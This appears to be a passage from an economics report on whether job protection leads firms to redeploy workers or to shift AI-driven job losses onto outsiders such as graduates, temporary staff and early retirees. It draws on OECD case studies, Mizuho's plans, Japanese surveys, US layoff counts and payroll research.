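Denmark is better evidence for a narrower point. Its clerks can lose their jobs to software without losing most of their income at once, and its employers don't have to fund two and a half years of pay. Danish taxpayers carry a large part of the cost instead. An American employer can also cut a job fairly cheaply, at about seven months' pay on Coatanlem and Coste's figures, but the dismissed clerk can expect much less from the state.

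## The view that job security leads firms to keep people and build AI around them

Dismissal costs may delay a firm's purchase of AI, and they also affect how the firm uses it afterwards. An insurer that must keep paying its sixty claims checkers has a reason to buy AI that makes them more productive, and to find other work for any it no longer needs to check claims. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs*, part of a report on Japan, gives long-term employment as one possible reason why fewer people seem to have lost their jobs to AI there than elsewhere.

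The argument rests on four claims: that firms treat secure employees' wages as a fixed cost, that they recover the cost of training over long careers, that broadly defined jobs make employees easy to reassign, and that secure workers resist new technology less. Each claim is plausible but faces a serious objection.

### Wages as a fixed cost

An employer that can dismiss people freely can use AI to save on their wages. Without that freedom, wages are closer to a fixed cost, like rent on a leased building, and the employer gains from AI only by getting more out of the people it already pays.

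Job security can also change which AI a firm buys. Suppose the insurer can choose between two systems at the same price. One takes over half of the checking, so thirty of the sixty checkers become surplus. At 60,000 euros a year each, an employer that dismisses them saves 1.8 million a year. The other system helps all sixty catch errors and fraud, which is worth an extra 20,000 euros per checker, or 1.2 million a year. An employer that can dismiss at will picks the first system. An insurer that has to keep everyone should pick it only if each of the thirty could produce more than 40,000 euros a year in another job. Dismissal costs can therefore tilt a firm towards augmentation, as well as lowering the break-even value of a redeployed worker, as in the worked example of the 100 clerks.

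But job security makes wages a fixed cost only for people the firm already employs, so the insurer might keep its sixty checkers and never hire another. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) tests this in a simulation where firms start with 250 jobs and AI workers then compete with people for them at 70 per cent of the human wage. Human employment falls by 12.2 workers on average, but by only 5.0 if dismissals are banned, and that smaller loss comes entirely from openings that AI wins. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it fits the earlier evidence that costly dismissals push firms to automate vacancies.

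A firm may also keep paying people it has no good use for. The Japanese word *madogiwazoku*, roughly "the people by the window", refers to employees whom companies keep on with little to do. Fixed wages give a manager a reason to look for new work for them, but there may not be any.

### Why a firm would pay for training

A firm that expects to keep someone for twenty years has more time to recover the cost of training. Say a course in using AI costs 3,000 euros and raises a worker's output by 1,500 a year, and the firm passes half of that on in higher pay. It keeps 750 a year and recovers its money in four years. The firm loses 1,500 euros if the worker leaves after two years and gains 12,000 if the worker stays for twenty.

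Economists long doubted that a firm could keep any of the gain from teaching general skills, which are just as useful to other employers. In Gary Becker's theory, competitors would bid up a trained worker's wage until it matched the worker's full output, so the firm would refuse to pay for the training. Yet German firms do pay for apprenticeships that teach general skills. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this in two papers of the late 1990s. If workers can't change jobs easily, or if other employers can't tell how good they are, training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the wage, and the firm keeps the difference. In their account, a country can settle into few resignations and much training, as in Germany, or many resignations and little training, as in the United States.

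Their theory depends on how hard it is for workers to leave, not on how hard it is to dismiss them. The two often go together in Japan, where pay rises with years of service, but a dismissal law alone would not lead firms to train workers. AI also shortens the time a firm has to recover the cost of training. If new software makes the course obsolete after two years, the firm loses 1,500 euros however long the worker stays.

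Japanese firms also don't clearly train more. The OECD's *Reaping the benefits of AI for performance at work and job quality* finds that Japan may lag behind other countries in company training for AI and in consulting workers about it. Ineffective training doesn't explain this. Japanese AI users who had both company training and training of their own were 19.7 percentage points more likely than those with neither to report that their performance had improved a lot, though stronger performers may also get more training.

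Older workers, whom lifetime employment has protected longest, seem to gain least from AI. In Japanese manufacturing, younger users were 20.1 percentage points more likely than older ones to report improvements from AI, averaged over five measures of performance and working conditions. In the other countries surveyed, the gap was 6.7 points. A firm has few years left to recover the cost of training a 57-year-old, and with a fixed retirement age it knows exactly how many.

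### Moving people and winning them over

Membership-type employment should make redeployment easier because the employee has no fixed post to defend. But the OECD suspects that this flexibility has a drawback, because a workforce of generalists in companies with steep hierarchies may get less out of AI. Managers and professionals in Japan were 6 to 7 points more likely than clerical workers to report a large improvement in their performance. The freedom to move people is also of limited use if AI reduces the work in every office department at once.

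American firms have redeployed some workers without any of this. *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (Milanez, 2023), the OECD's report on 96 cases of AI adoption in eight countries, describes an aerospace manufacturer with US operations that installed cameras and software to track tools around its factory. The workers who had tracked them with clipboards kept their jobs and spent more time on their other tasks, without needing a transfer.

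The last claim is that people who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to hide what they know from the team building the AI, which needs that knowledge. At a British financial firm in Milanez's study, a worker who spent six months helping to develop an automation system found the experience rewarding.

However, long service can also make workers less open to change. An Austrian steel manufacturer installed AI to straighten rods, a task its workers had done by hand. It kept its existing staff off the new machines because a production manager thought they were attached to the old way of working and no longer believed in improvements. The company hired younger people to run the machines, transferred 80 per cent of those who had worked on the old machine, and let the rest retire. Nearly all the existing workers kept an income, but the firm built the AI around new hires.

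### What the OECD case studies found

Researchers in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States carried out the case studies in 2021 and 2022. They interviewed 343 people, mostly in finance and manufacturing. JILPT ran the Japanese part, interviewing 50 people at four financial and five manufacturing companies.

In 77 per cent of the cases, AI did not change the number of jobs in the occupation it affected most. In the other 23 per cent, the number of jobs fell. About half of those firms moved people to other work, and the rest waited for them to leave. JILPT's *AI Technology Implemented in the Workplaces and Its Impact on Workers* (2024) reports no dismissals in any of the eight countries, but Milanez writes of very limited redundancies. A union representative at a Canadian financial company told her team that redundancies do happen there,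 usually a handful at a time, and that they add up.

American firms behaved much like Japanese ones, which counts against the view that job security explains redeployment. A US bank that used AI to check customers' identities at cash machines wanted to slow its hiring and grow with the same staff. A personnel manager at a US electronics maker said the company dealt with surplus jobs through attrition or negotiation with the union. Firms had other reasons to keep people, such as labour shortages, loyalty to long-serving staff, and doubts about whether the software would last. An Austrian insurer kept employees who could still index documents by hand in case its system failed. The bank and the insurer would have had those reasons under any dismissal law. The sample probably also underrepresents layoffs, since a company that has just sacked its call-centre staff is unlikely to invite researchers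 in.

Japan does stand out on working conditions, though the improvements were much the same everywhere: safer work, less fatigue and more satisfying tasks. Iwatsuki (2025), who led the Japanese fieldwork, compared the cases across countries in *Position of Japan Regarding Changes in Work Environment Following Introduction of AI*. A Japanese steelmaker with 15,000 employees gave its maintenance workers AI that searched past faults and suggested repairs. They no longer had to walk back to a distant office to look up old cases, and they called colleagues in from their days off less often.

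In other countries, AI also made some jobs worse. Managers at a British financial firm expected staff to use automation to "get more done". A chatbot at another British firm recorded how long customer service staff spent on calls and which files they opened. At a financial company in a country Milanez does not name, AI prompted staff to sell as well as answer questions, and their group had to make an offer in at least half of its conversations. Iwatsuki found almost nothing like this in the nine Japanese companies, though some older employees at an insurer may have struggled to learn a new system.

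The closest case to an exception was a bank with 600 employees that used AI for the first screening of mortgage applications. Each case took less time, but applications rose sharply, partly because interest rates were very low, and the screening officers became busier. The bank gave other staff temporary second assignments in screening and reorganised the office. Membership-type employment is supposed to make this kind of adjustment easy.

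Iwatsuki attributes the difference to how the companies responded, in particular how they reorganised tasks, set workloads, changed what they demanded of staff, and dealt with employee representatives. At an insurer with 20,000 employees, AI first suggested answers to call-centre advisers and later handled simple enquiries itself. The company gave the advisers a wider range of work. A senior adviser who helped train the chatbot was pleased to see it become more accurate.

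The evidence from these nine companies doesn't establish that lifetime employment caused their responses. Eight had a union, in a country where only about one employee in six belongs to one, and most had more than 1,000 staff. Unions, money, careful management and secure jobs usually occur together in companies like these, so it's impossible to tell which one mattered. The only company without a union was the bank where the workload rose, but one case proves little.

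Iwatsuki's result does not seem to come from interviewing too few workers, which would have hidden problems because managers and developers spoke more warmly of AI than the people using it. Workers and their representatives made up 17 of the 50 Japanese interviewees, or 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent across all eight countries and 20 per cent in the United States. A 2019 survey of Japanese workers by Isamu Yamamoto, which Iwatsuki cites, gives more reason for caution. It linked reorganising tasks around AI to greater job satisfaction and also to more stress.

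JILPT's findings on pay fit the theory more closely. In other countries, some workers earned more after AI made their work more demanding, and some earned less after it made their work simpler. In the Japanese cases, wages neither rose nor fell in this way, as one would expect if pay is tied to the person rather than the job. The insurer's redeployed checkers would keep their salaries, but those who learned to do harder work with AI would have to wait for the usual pay rise.

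### Generative AI in two Japanese companies

None of these cases involved generative AI, which produces text, images or program code and spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The systems the researchers studied checked electronic components, estimated repair costs from photographs of damaged cars, or answered routine questions. They could take over narrow tasks but could not write a report or a computer program, so they threatened office staff less than current AI does.

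Iwatsuki (2026) returned to the subject in a JILPT study of two companies, J in information technology and K in manufacturing. Each has more than 5,000 employees and a union. J had given all its employees ChatGPT and added a chatbot that answers staff questions to head office. K had built its own system in 2023 and bought ChatGPT for some departments in 2025.

Both companies used AI mainly to help with programming, ideas and similar work, and spent the time saved on more valuable tasks. At J, people who were not engineers began to write and correct some programs. Staff at both companies also took on the new task of catching the AI's false statements, which J's employees found easier in code than in document summaries. J's employees did not feel that their total working hours had fallen.

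The effect on employment and pay was unknown at K, but neither had changed at J, so J's union did not negotiate over whether the company should introduce generative AI. It asked for equal access, and the two sides agreed to offer training to every employee. They also discussed the use of AI in hiring and staff appraisal. This supports the claim that secure workers resist AI less, at least where a union trusts the company not to cut jobs.

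Some skills did lose value at J. Employees who were bad at thinking up ideas stopped asking colleagues for help, and the company worried that people would learn fewer of the basics. The evidence is thin, since Iwatsuki spoke to managers and union officials rather than ordinary users, and two companies already comfortable with AI can't represent Japan. Both companies also used AI as an assistant, and the case for building AI around people will be harder to make when an agent can complete the whole claim.

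*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds no detectable effect of early generative AI use on the tasks that workers in European countries report gaining or losing. One explanation it offers is that firms are fitting AI into existing work. If so, neither wholesale replacement nor thorough redesign of jobs had gone far by the time of the survey.

### What workers report

In 2024, JILPT asked Japanese workers some of the questions that the OECD had asked workers in seven other countries in 2022. The figures below cover workers in finance and manufacturing companies that use AI.

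| Share of workers, per cent | Japan, 2024 | Seven other countries, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Know someone in their company who lost a job because of AI: finance | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| Know someone in their company who lost a job because of AI: manufacturing | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| Worried about losing their own job to AI in the next ten years: finance | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| Worried about losing their own job to AI in the next ten years: manufacturing | 71.3 | 65.8 |

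As the argument predicts, there is a gap in finance, but there is none in manufacturing. Lifetime employment is centred on large manufacturers, so if it were the main reason fewer Japanese workers know of job losses, there should be a gap in manufacturing too.

The different survey years complicate the comparison. The Japanese workers answered after ChatGPT spread and the others before, so the Japanese workers had two more years in which to see colleagues lose their jobs. That would make the true gap in finance wider than it looks. But Japanese companies have been slower to adopt AI, so they have had less time to cut jobs. The wording of the question also matters, because a worker whose colleague moved to another department or accepted voluntary retirement might well answer no.

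The OECD also mentions Japan's shortage of workers. Among Japanese workers in companies that use AI, 16.7 per cent of those whose company was short of staff knew someone who had lost a job to AI, against 20.3 per cent of the rest. The same dismissal law covers both groups, so the difference suggests that shortages protect jobs to some extent on their own. Both figures are higher than those for finance and manufacturing, so Japanese workers in other industries probably know of more losses. The comparison with other countries covers only those two sectors and may therefore understate job losses in Japan.

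Japanese workers are also more worried about the next ten years. The OECD thinks this may be because they expect their companies to use much more AI, or because they know less about AI. The employment system may also be a reason. A fifty-year-old Japanese worker whose skills are mostly specific to one firm loses more by being pushed out than an American who has changed jobs six times, so even a small risk can be frightening. This weakens the claim that job security calms people, though worried employees may still cooperate with their employer, as J's union did.

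### What happened with industrial robots

Industrial robots offer an earlier test, since firms in the United States, Germany and Japan installed many of them under quite different employment rules. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) reports that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in a 2020 study of American local labour markets, found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

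Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Südekum and Nicole Wößner found that each robot installed in Germany between 1994 and 2014 eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, some 275,000 in all, but that new jobs in services made up for them. Workers in the industries that installed the most robots became more likely to stay with their employer, often doing different tasks. Manufacturing employment shrank because firms hired fewer young people.

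Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found that robots increased employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. A 1 per cent fall in the price of robots raised the number of robots by about 1.5 per cent and employment by 0.44 per cent. One more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent.

Suppose factories in a district with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, install 60 more robots. On the American estimate, about 200 fewer people would have jobs. On the German estimate, factories would have about 120 fewer jobs and other employers about 120 more. On the Japanese estimate, about 1,300 more people would have jobs.

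The order matches the argument, since employment did worst in the country with the weakest protection. But redeployment can't explain 1,300 extra jobs from 60 robots. Growth in sales is a likelier cause. Robots cut costs for Japanese car and electronics makers, which sold much of their output abroad and needed more workers to meet demand. The methods also differ, since the American and German teams compared areas with different mixes of industry, while the Japanese team used differences in how fast prices fell for different kinds of robot, such as welding and assembly robots.

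The German study is the best evidence for redeployment because it follows workers inside their firms. It shows employers keeping their workers and giving them new tasks as robots spread, which is close to what this view implies. It doesn't isolate the effect of dismissal law, since German workers also had works councils, strong unions and apprenticeships in broad trades. AI may also spread faster than robots did. German factories had twenty years for workers to retire or retrain, while an insurer adopting AI may have less time.

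### The study of 12,000 European firms

The largest study of AI and jobs in Europe seems to support the optimistic view, but it does not measure what AI agents do, because its survey question also covered big data analytics. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used a survey of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, about 800 of them American. They found that AI raised output per worker by an average of 4 per cent and did not reduce employment in the short run. The gains came mainly from giving workers more equipment and software, which economists call capital deepening, and went mostly to medium and large firms. Pay also rose in firms that used AI.

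Training made a considerable difference, which supports the second claim in the argument, but the published summaries differ on how much. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, each extra percentage point of spending on training raised AI's effect on productivity by 5.9 per cent, while Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) reports a multiplication by 5.9. A gain of 4 per cent would become about 4.2 per cent on the first reading and nearly 24 per cent on the second. Slashdot's equivalent figure for software and data is 2.4 per cent, so on that account training mattered more than twice as much.

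None of this shows that Europe's employment rules protected anyone. Firms that adopt AI may just be better run, so Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the share of those that had adopted AI to predict whether the European firm would. They chose American firms because these operate under different laws and policies, so their choices would reflect the technology rather than European conditions. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it deliberately leaves out the influence of institutions. The estimates also control for fixed differences between countries and combine Denmark, Italy and the rest of the European Union into one average.

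If job security leads firms to keep people, we would expect American firms to be losing jobs to AI where European firms are not. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares industries on both continents and finds no clear link between AI use and employment. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, by a similar margin in Europe and the United States. Stefania Albanesi and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing European countries with one another. According to Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, they found that AI was associated with higher employment in most countries, but by very different amounts. They give employment protection as one possible reason for the differences, along with education, competition and how quickly firms adopt new technology.

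The 4 per cent gain is also too small to test the argument. It would free up the work of two or three of the insurer's sixty checkers, and about that many people leave an office of that size in an ordinary year. An American insurer could therefore absorb the gain without dismissing anyone, and a Japanese insurer could do so without finding anyone new work. Dismissal rules would start to matter if AI took over thirty of the sixty jobs within a year or two. Mizuho's plan for its clerical staff suggests that Japan's large banks may face a change on that scale sooner than most firms.

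## Who loses work: dismissed staff, early retirees or people never hired

Mizuho, Japan's third-largest bank, expects AI to take over work equal to 5,000 of its 15,000 clerical posts in Japan within ten years, and it has promised not to lay anyone off. If it keeps that promise, its current clerical staff will not lose their jobs to AI, but the people who would have been hired into those 5,000 posts will have to look for work elsewhere.

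A third view of job security, based on cases like this, is that protection does little to stop AI from replacing people and mainly affects which people lose work. An employer that can't easily dismiss its permanent staff cuts costs where law and custom give less protection. It lets agency contracts lapse, buys less from outside suppliers, recruits fewer graduates and pays older employees to leave. Economists have long divided labour markets into insiders, whose jobs are expensive to end, and outsiders, who bear most of the effects of economic shocks. Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why European unemployment stayed high.

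### Why protection can favour AI for new work

In the earlier example of the growing firm that needs another clerk, the risk of a costly dismissal can lead the employer to choose AI instead. Under lifetime employment, the firm may never dismiss the clerk, so it risks paying a salary for decades after the work has gone.

Suppose the insurer starts selling pet insurance and needs one more claims checker. A person costs 60,000 euros a year. An AI agent costs 75,000 a year for the first three years, because a specialist has to correct its mistakes, but the managers expect it to cost 30,000 a year after that. An insurer with American dismissal costs can hire a person for three years at 180,000, pay seven months' salary, or 35,000, to end the job, and then switch to the agent. This costs 215,000 over the three years, compared with 225,000 for using the agent from the start, so the insurer hires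 the person.

An insurer that keeps its staff until retirement can't switch so cheaply. If it hires the checker, it will still be paying 60,000 in the fourth year for work the agent could do for 30,000. Using the agent from the start costs 45,000 more over the first three years, but the insurer recovers that in the next eighteen months, so it buys the agent.

The result depends on the insurer having no other use for the checker. If it could move the checker in the fourth year to work worth 60,000 a year, hiring would be the better choice by 45,000. Large Japanese companies have many departments, are often short of staff, and recruit graduates partly as future managers, so many of them could make such a move. The argument is strongest for firms that are no longer growing and for work that AI is reducing across the whole company at once.

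### Mizuho's two plans

Mizuho's AI plan is the best-known Japanese example. According to FStech's *Mizuho to replace 5,000 administrative roles with AI*, the bank will spend up to 100 billion yen, about $640 million, on AI over the three years to fiscal 2028. It expects the systems to do much of the document checking and data entry at the centres that handle account openings, remittances and customer details. It plans to retrain the clerks and move them into selling investment products, corporate sales and analytical support.

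The Star's *Mizuho plans to replace 5,000 clerical jobs with AI in 10 years* quotes the bank's statement that the plan "is not a headcount reduction." The Yomiuri newspaper, which broke the story, described the method as a mixture of redeployment, attrition and reduced hiring. Both descriptions can be true, since clerks who move to sales keep jobs at the bank and the bank does not replace those who retire.

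Five thousand posts over ten years is 500 a year, or 3.3 per cent of the present clerical staff. Where people stay for about forty years, roughly 2.5 per cent reach retirement age in an average year, and a few more resign. Attrition could therefore account for most of the reduction. The bank would have to transfer few people against their wishes, and its promise not to dismiss anyone may have constrained it very little.

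The bank plans to cut clerical roles with AI at half the yearly rate of the decade to fiscal 2025, when it removed about 10,000 through ordinary digitalisation. AI can already do much of this work, so the ten-year schedule probably reflects how quickly the bank can retrain people and let others retire.

Mizuho had announced a much larger reduction in 2017. Finextra's *Mizuho to cut 19000 jobs close 100 branches in long term restructuring* describes a plan to cut positions from 79,000 to 60,000 by 2027 and close 100 of 500 branches. The bank blamed rapid technological change and a difficult business environment. Its rivals Mitsubishi UFJ and Sumitomo Mitsui planned to cut about 9,500 jobs and work equivalent to 4,000 jobs, respectively, according to The Citizen's *Japan bank Mizuho eyes cutting workforce by one-third*. Even then, Mizuho did not expect to seek voluntary departures in Japan,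 according to a source cited in finews.asia's *Mizuho Considering Thousands of Job Cuts*.

It is hard to tell how far the bank got with its planned reduction because counts of its starting workforce differ. The first press reports in 2017 gave it about 60,000 employees, not 79,000, perhaps because they left out temporary staff. In October 2026 it had about 50,000, according to 오 (2026), in *AI가 기업 인력운용도 바꿔"...미즈호FG, 영업·사무직 AI 개발로 전환*, a Korean report that draws on the Nikkei newspaper. Its workforce has therefore shrunk by about 10,000, roughly half of what it planned, if it started at 60,000, or by about 29,000, well past its target, if it started at 79,000.

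Both plans run for ten years and rely on attrition, but the bank described them differently. In 2017, with interest rates below zero and profits falling, it told investors it would cut 19,000 jobs. In 2026, with workers scarce, it told the public it was cutting none. According to the October report, Mizuho will also train sales and clerical staff to develop AI, and it wants several thousand such people in ten years' time. Many of the displaced clerks were supposed to move into sales, so the bank seems to expect sales work to change too.

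### Fewer graduates, more specialists

If job protection shifts the loss onto people whom firms never hire, the effect should show up in Japanese recruitment. A Kyodo News survey of 111 leading companies in spring 2026 found that 25 (23 per cent) planned to take fewer new graduates in fiscal 2027, up 11 percentage points in a year. For the first time in five years, more companies planned to reduce graduate hiring than to increase it. News On Japan's *AI Reshapes Japan's Job Market* reports that some wanted experienced people instead, but more mentioned digitalisation and efficiency.

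Sixty-six of the companies expected AI to replace some of their work by about 2030, and most of these put the share at between 10 and 30 per cent. Kyodo also asked which groups AI would affect, and companies could choose several:

| Group | Companies that expect AI to affect it |
|---|---|
| Non-regular and temporary workers | 56 |
| New graduates and younger employees | 53 |
| Mid-career employees and team leaders | 49 |
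| Managers | 45 |
| Executives | 32 |

The displacement argument predicts this order, with the least protected workers at the top, but the differences are small. Almost as many companies expected an effect on managers, who are firmly inside the employment system, as on temporary workers. "Affect" may mean anything from losing a contract to learning a new program.

In an October 2026 survey, 22 per cent of Japanese companies said they might cut hiring within three years if AI made their work more efficient, starting with data entry, document preparation and other back-office jobs. They wanted more people in data, digital and IT planning, and ruled out cutting staff across the board (최, 2026, *AI 효율화"⋯日기업 22%, 3년 뒤 채용 축소 검토*).

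The third survey seems to contradict both. Azusa & Co. asked 246 listed companies what had happened to their staffing after they adopted AI and other new technology. Of these, 28 per cent were adding people, 17 per cent had reduced or reassigned staff, and 49 per cent had seen no effect or thought it was too early for one. Asia Business Daily's *Completely Different from the US* presents this as proof of a Japanese strategy of using AI to create new business.

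Azusa's 17 per cent combines companies that shed people with companies that moved them, an important difference for a lifetime employer. Of all respondents, 80 per cent were short of people who can redesign a business around digital tools, and few companies recruit such people straight from university. A company can therefore increase its total staff and still hire fewer graduates. Together, the three surveys suggest that Japanese firms are hiring fewer beginners for office work and more experienced people for technical work. However, the evidence is mostly plans, and a shortage of young workers may prevent firms from carrying out some of them.

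People who are never hired because of AI are hard to count. The OECD asked workers whether a colleague had lost a job to AI, but their answers don't cover graduates whom a company decided not to recruit.

Losses among outside suppliers are also easy to miss, because a company that translates its contracts with AI instead of sending them to an agency has cut no employee, and no dismissal rule applies. *翻訳業が苦境、利益は3年で7割減* (2026), by the Japanese credit research firm 東京商工リサーチ, finds that translation companies' profits fell by 70 per cent in three years as AI improved, and that competition with AI bankrupted at least one of them. This is among the clearest Japanese evidence of losses to AI, and these losses fall on people who were never in the lifetime employment system.

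### Early retirement

Older regular employees are the best protected workers in Japan, but large companies are paying thousands of them to leave. The credit research firm Tokyo Shoko Research counted 43 listed companies that invited early or voluntary retirement in 2025. Companies used to do this when they were losing money, but about 70 per cent of the 43 were profitable.

Mitsubishi Electric offered early retirement to staff aged 53 or over while it was heading for a record profit. In the parent company 2,378 people applied, and the group total should reach about 4,700, according to *More Profit-Making Companies Cutting Jobs in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Adnkronos. Panasonic expected about 12,000 people to go. Together, the two groups are losing more than three times as many people in about a year as Mizuho plans to move out of clerical work in ten years.

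Companies make the offers to people in their fifties because paying them to leave costs less than employing them until retirement. An employee of 55 who earns 10 million yen a year and will retire at 60 costs the company another 50 million yen in salary, while two years' pay to leave now costs 20 million. Because the employee agrees to leave, the company doesn't have to pass the four tests.

Some people who accept early retirement do well. Panasonic asked for 10,000 volunteers and got 12,000, and News On Japan's *Japanese Companies Turn To Early Retirement* reports extra payments of 50 to 60 million yen in some cases. The same article follows Katsuo Okada, who retired early at 57 with two years' salary after 34 years in sales. He applied for nearly 100 jobs without an offer and rarely got an interview. After some months he found work at an accounting office in his home town.

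Reviews of staffing in light of AI explain only part of this. Companies hired heavily around the time of the bubble economy in the late 1980s, so they now have many people in their fifties and too few in their thirties, and they want to correct that while they can afford to. They are also moving from household appliances and petrol cars into other businesses. The drug maker Daiichi Sankyo is offering early retirement for the second year in a row while its business is sound. *〈再びMRに大ナタ〉第一三共が｢2年連続のリストラ｣へ* (印南, 2026) links the offer to a reorganisation that includes its sales representatives, not to AI. It would be a mistake to add the 43 companies to a tally of jobs lost to AI.

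Early-retirement programmes show that employment protection doesn't keep everyone in their jobs. It makes departures more expensive for the company, which pays for the group whose departure saves it the most. An older employee who leaves with a good package is better off than a temporary worker whose contract ends, so calling both of them losers is imprecise.

### American layoffs and the reasons employers give

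In the United States, where dismissing staff costs firms little, the argument implies that insiders should lose their jobs directly to AI. Announced layoffs seem at first to confirm this. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, has counted announced cuts for decades and has tracked AI as a stated reason since 2023. Its November count, published in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), lists 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Employers attributed 142,393 of these, or 21 per cent, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which uses the same count. That is more than two and a half times the 54,836 for all of 2025.

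The total moves erratically, however. The figures for August to October below come from subtracting the other periods from the whole.

| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

A few very large announcements evidently drive the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI, so one big employer's choice of words can change a month's result. May alone contributed 38,579 of these cuts, more than a quarter of the year's total, according to CME Group (2026). The difference between the August and November counts does not reflect a change in software's ability to do office work.

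Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) objects that the count records the reasons employers gave without checking what caused the cuts. An employer may prefer to cite AI because it sounds like progress, rather than admit to falling sales or earlier over-hiring. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that her firm's data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

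Some of the job cuts that companies now attribute to AI may be ones they would once have called restructuring. Cuts attributed to other causes fell from about 1.1 million in the first eleven months of 2025 to 550,000 in the same months of 2026. Nearly half of that fall came from government, which had cut very heavily the year before, but relabelling may explain some of the rest. These totals are small compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in a normal month.

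Some companies announce job cuts years ahead. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and a company can do much of that by not replacing people who leave. The Challenger count does not separate layoffs due soon from those due later, so some of the American cuts that look like dismissals may turn out to be attrition of the kind Mizuho plans.

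Other job cuts help pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work of the people leaving. In October 2026, Microsoft offered about 60,000 people, a quarter of its staff, favourable terms for leaving. 東洋経済オンライン's *マイクロソフトが｢6万人の希望退職｣を募る事情* (2026), a translated New York Times article, describes the offer as a way to hold down costs while the company spends heavily on AI. The offer is in effect a voluntary retirement programme, although Microsoft could legally have dismissed these staff.

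The numbers still have some value as evidence. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprints a report in which Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said AI was "back in a big way" in November, and the companies citing it now included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms. Real insurers are now in the situation of the hypothetical one with sixty claims checkers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry and more than in November 2008, and their total for the year is up 133 per cent.

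### Young workers in American payroll data

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements because they show who is employed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do and followed employment in each by age group. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

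Those raw figures could reflect trouble at particular companies, so the economists also compared exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. If a firm loses customers, young people in all its occupations should be affected alike. After this adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. An update later in 2025 put the fall at 16 per cent. Pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while young workers' employment held up where AI mainly helps people.

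Critics question the cause and the timing. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both affected young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing jobs within a firm removes only shocks that affect all its occupations equally, so a firm that over-hired programmers would still look like one that replaced them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the pattern persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and that the occupations most exposed to AI are not the ones most sensitive to interest rates. ADP's customers are also not a random sample of American employers. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had not been changing unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. But young people in exposed jobs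 are a small part of the workforce, so both findings can be correct.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard used résumés and job advertisements covering some 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell behind that at other firms, and the gap reached nearly 8 per cent after six quarters, while senior employment kept rising.

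The Harvard data also separate departures from new hires, and they show that the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring. Adopters did not dismiss juniors at a higher rate. Similarly, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in early 2026, using household survey data, that young people in exposed occupations were not losing jobs more often, but fewer were getting them. The Harvard method identifies adopters by their advertisements for AI specialists. Such firms are probably larger and more ambitious than others, so their juniors might have fared differently anyway. The method also misses firms that adopted AI by buying subscriptions.

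This evidence fits poorly with the third view of job security. American employers may dismiss juniors at any time, yet they adjusted mainly by not hiring. Leaving a vacancy unfilled requires no severance, notice or difficult conversation, and it frightens the remaining staff less than dismissals would, so it is the easiest method under any law. Job protection therefore can't be the main reason young people bear the loss. German factories also took on fewer young people as robots spread, and Mizuho intends to hire fewer clerks, but an American firm might have done the same.

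Employment protection may still make the effect larger. Testing this would require comparing young workers in exposed jobs across countries with different dismissal rules. The closest evidence so far comes from Denmark, where dismissing staff is about as easy as in America. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024 and could rule out average effects of more than a percentage point or two. Weak dismissal rules therefore also look like a poor predictor of the effect, although the study ends before AI agents came into wide use.

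### What executives report and expect

Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had not changed employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives described the effects so far as small and expected somewhat larger ones.

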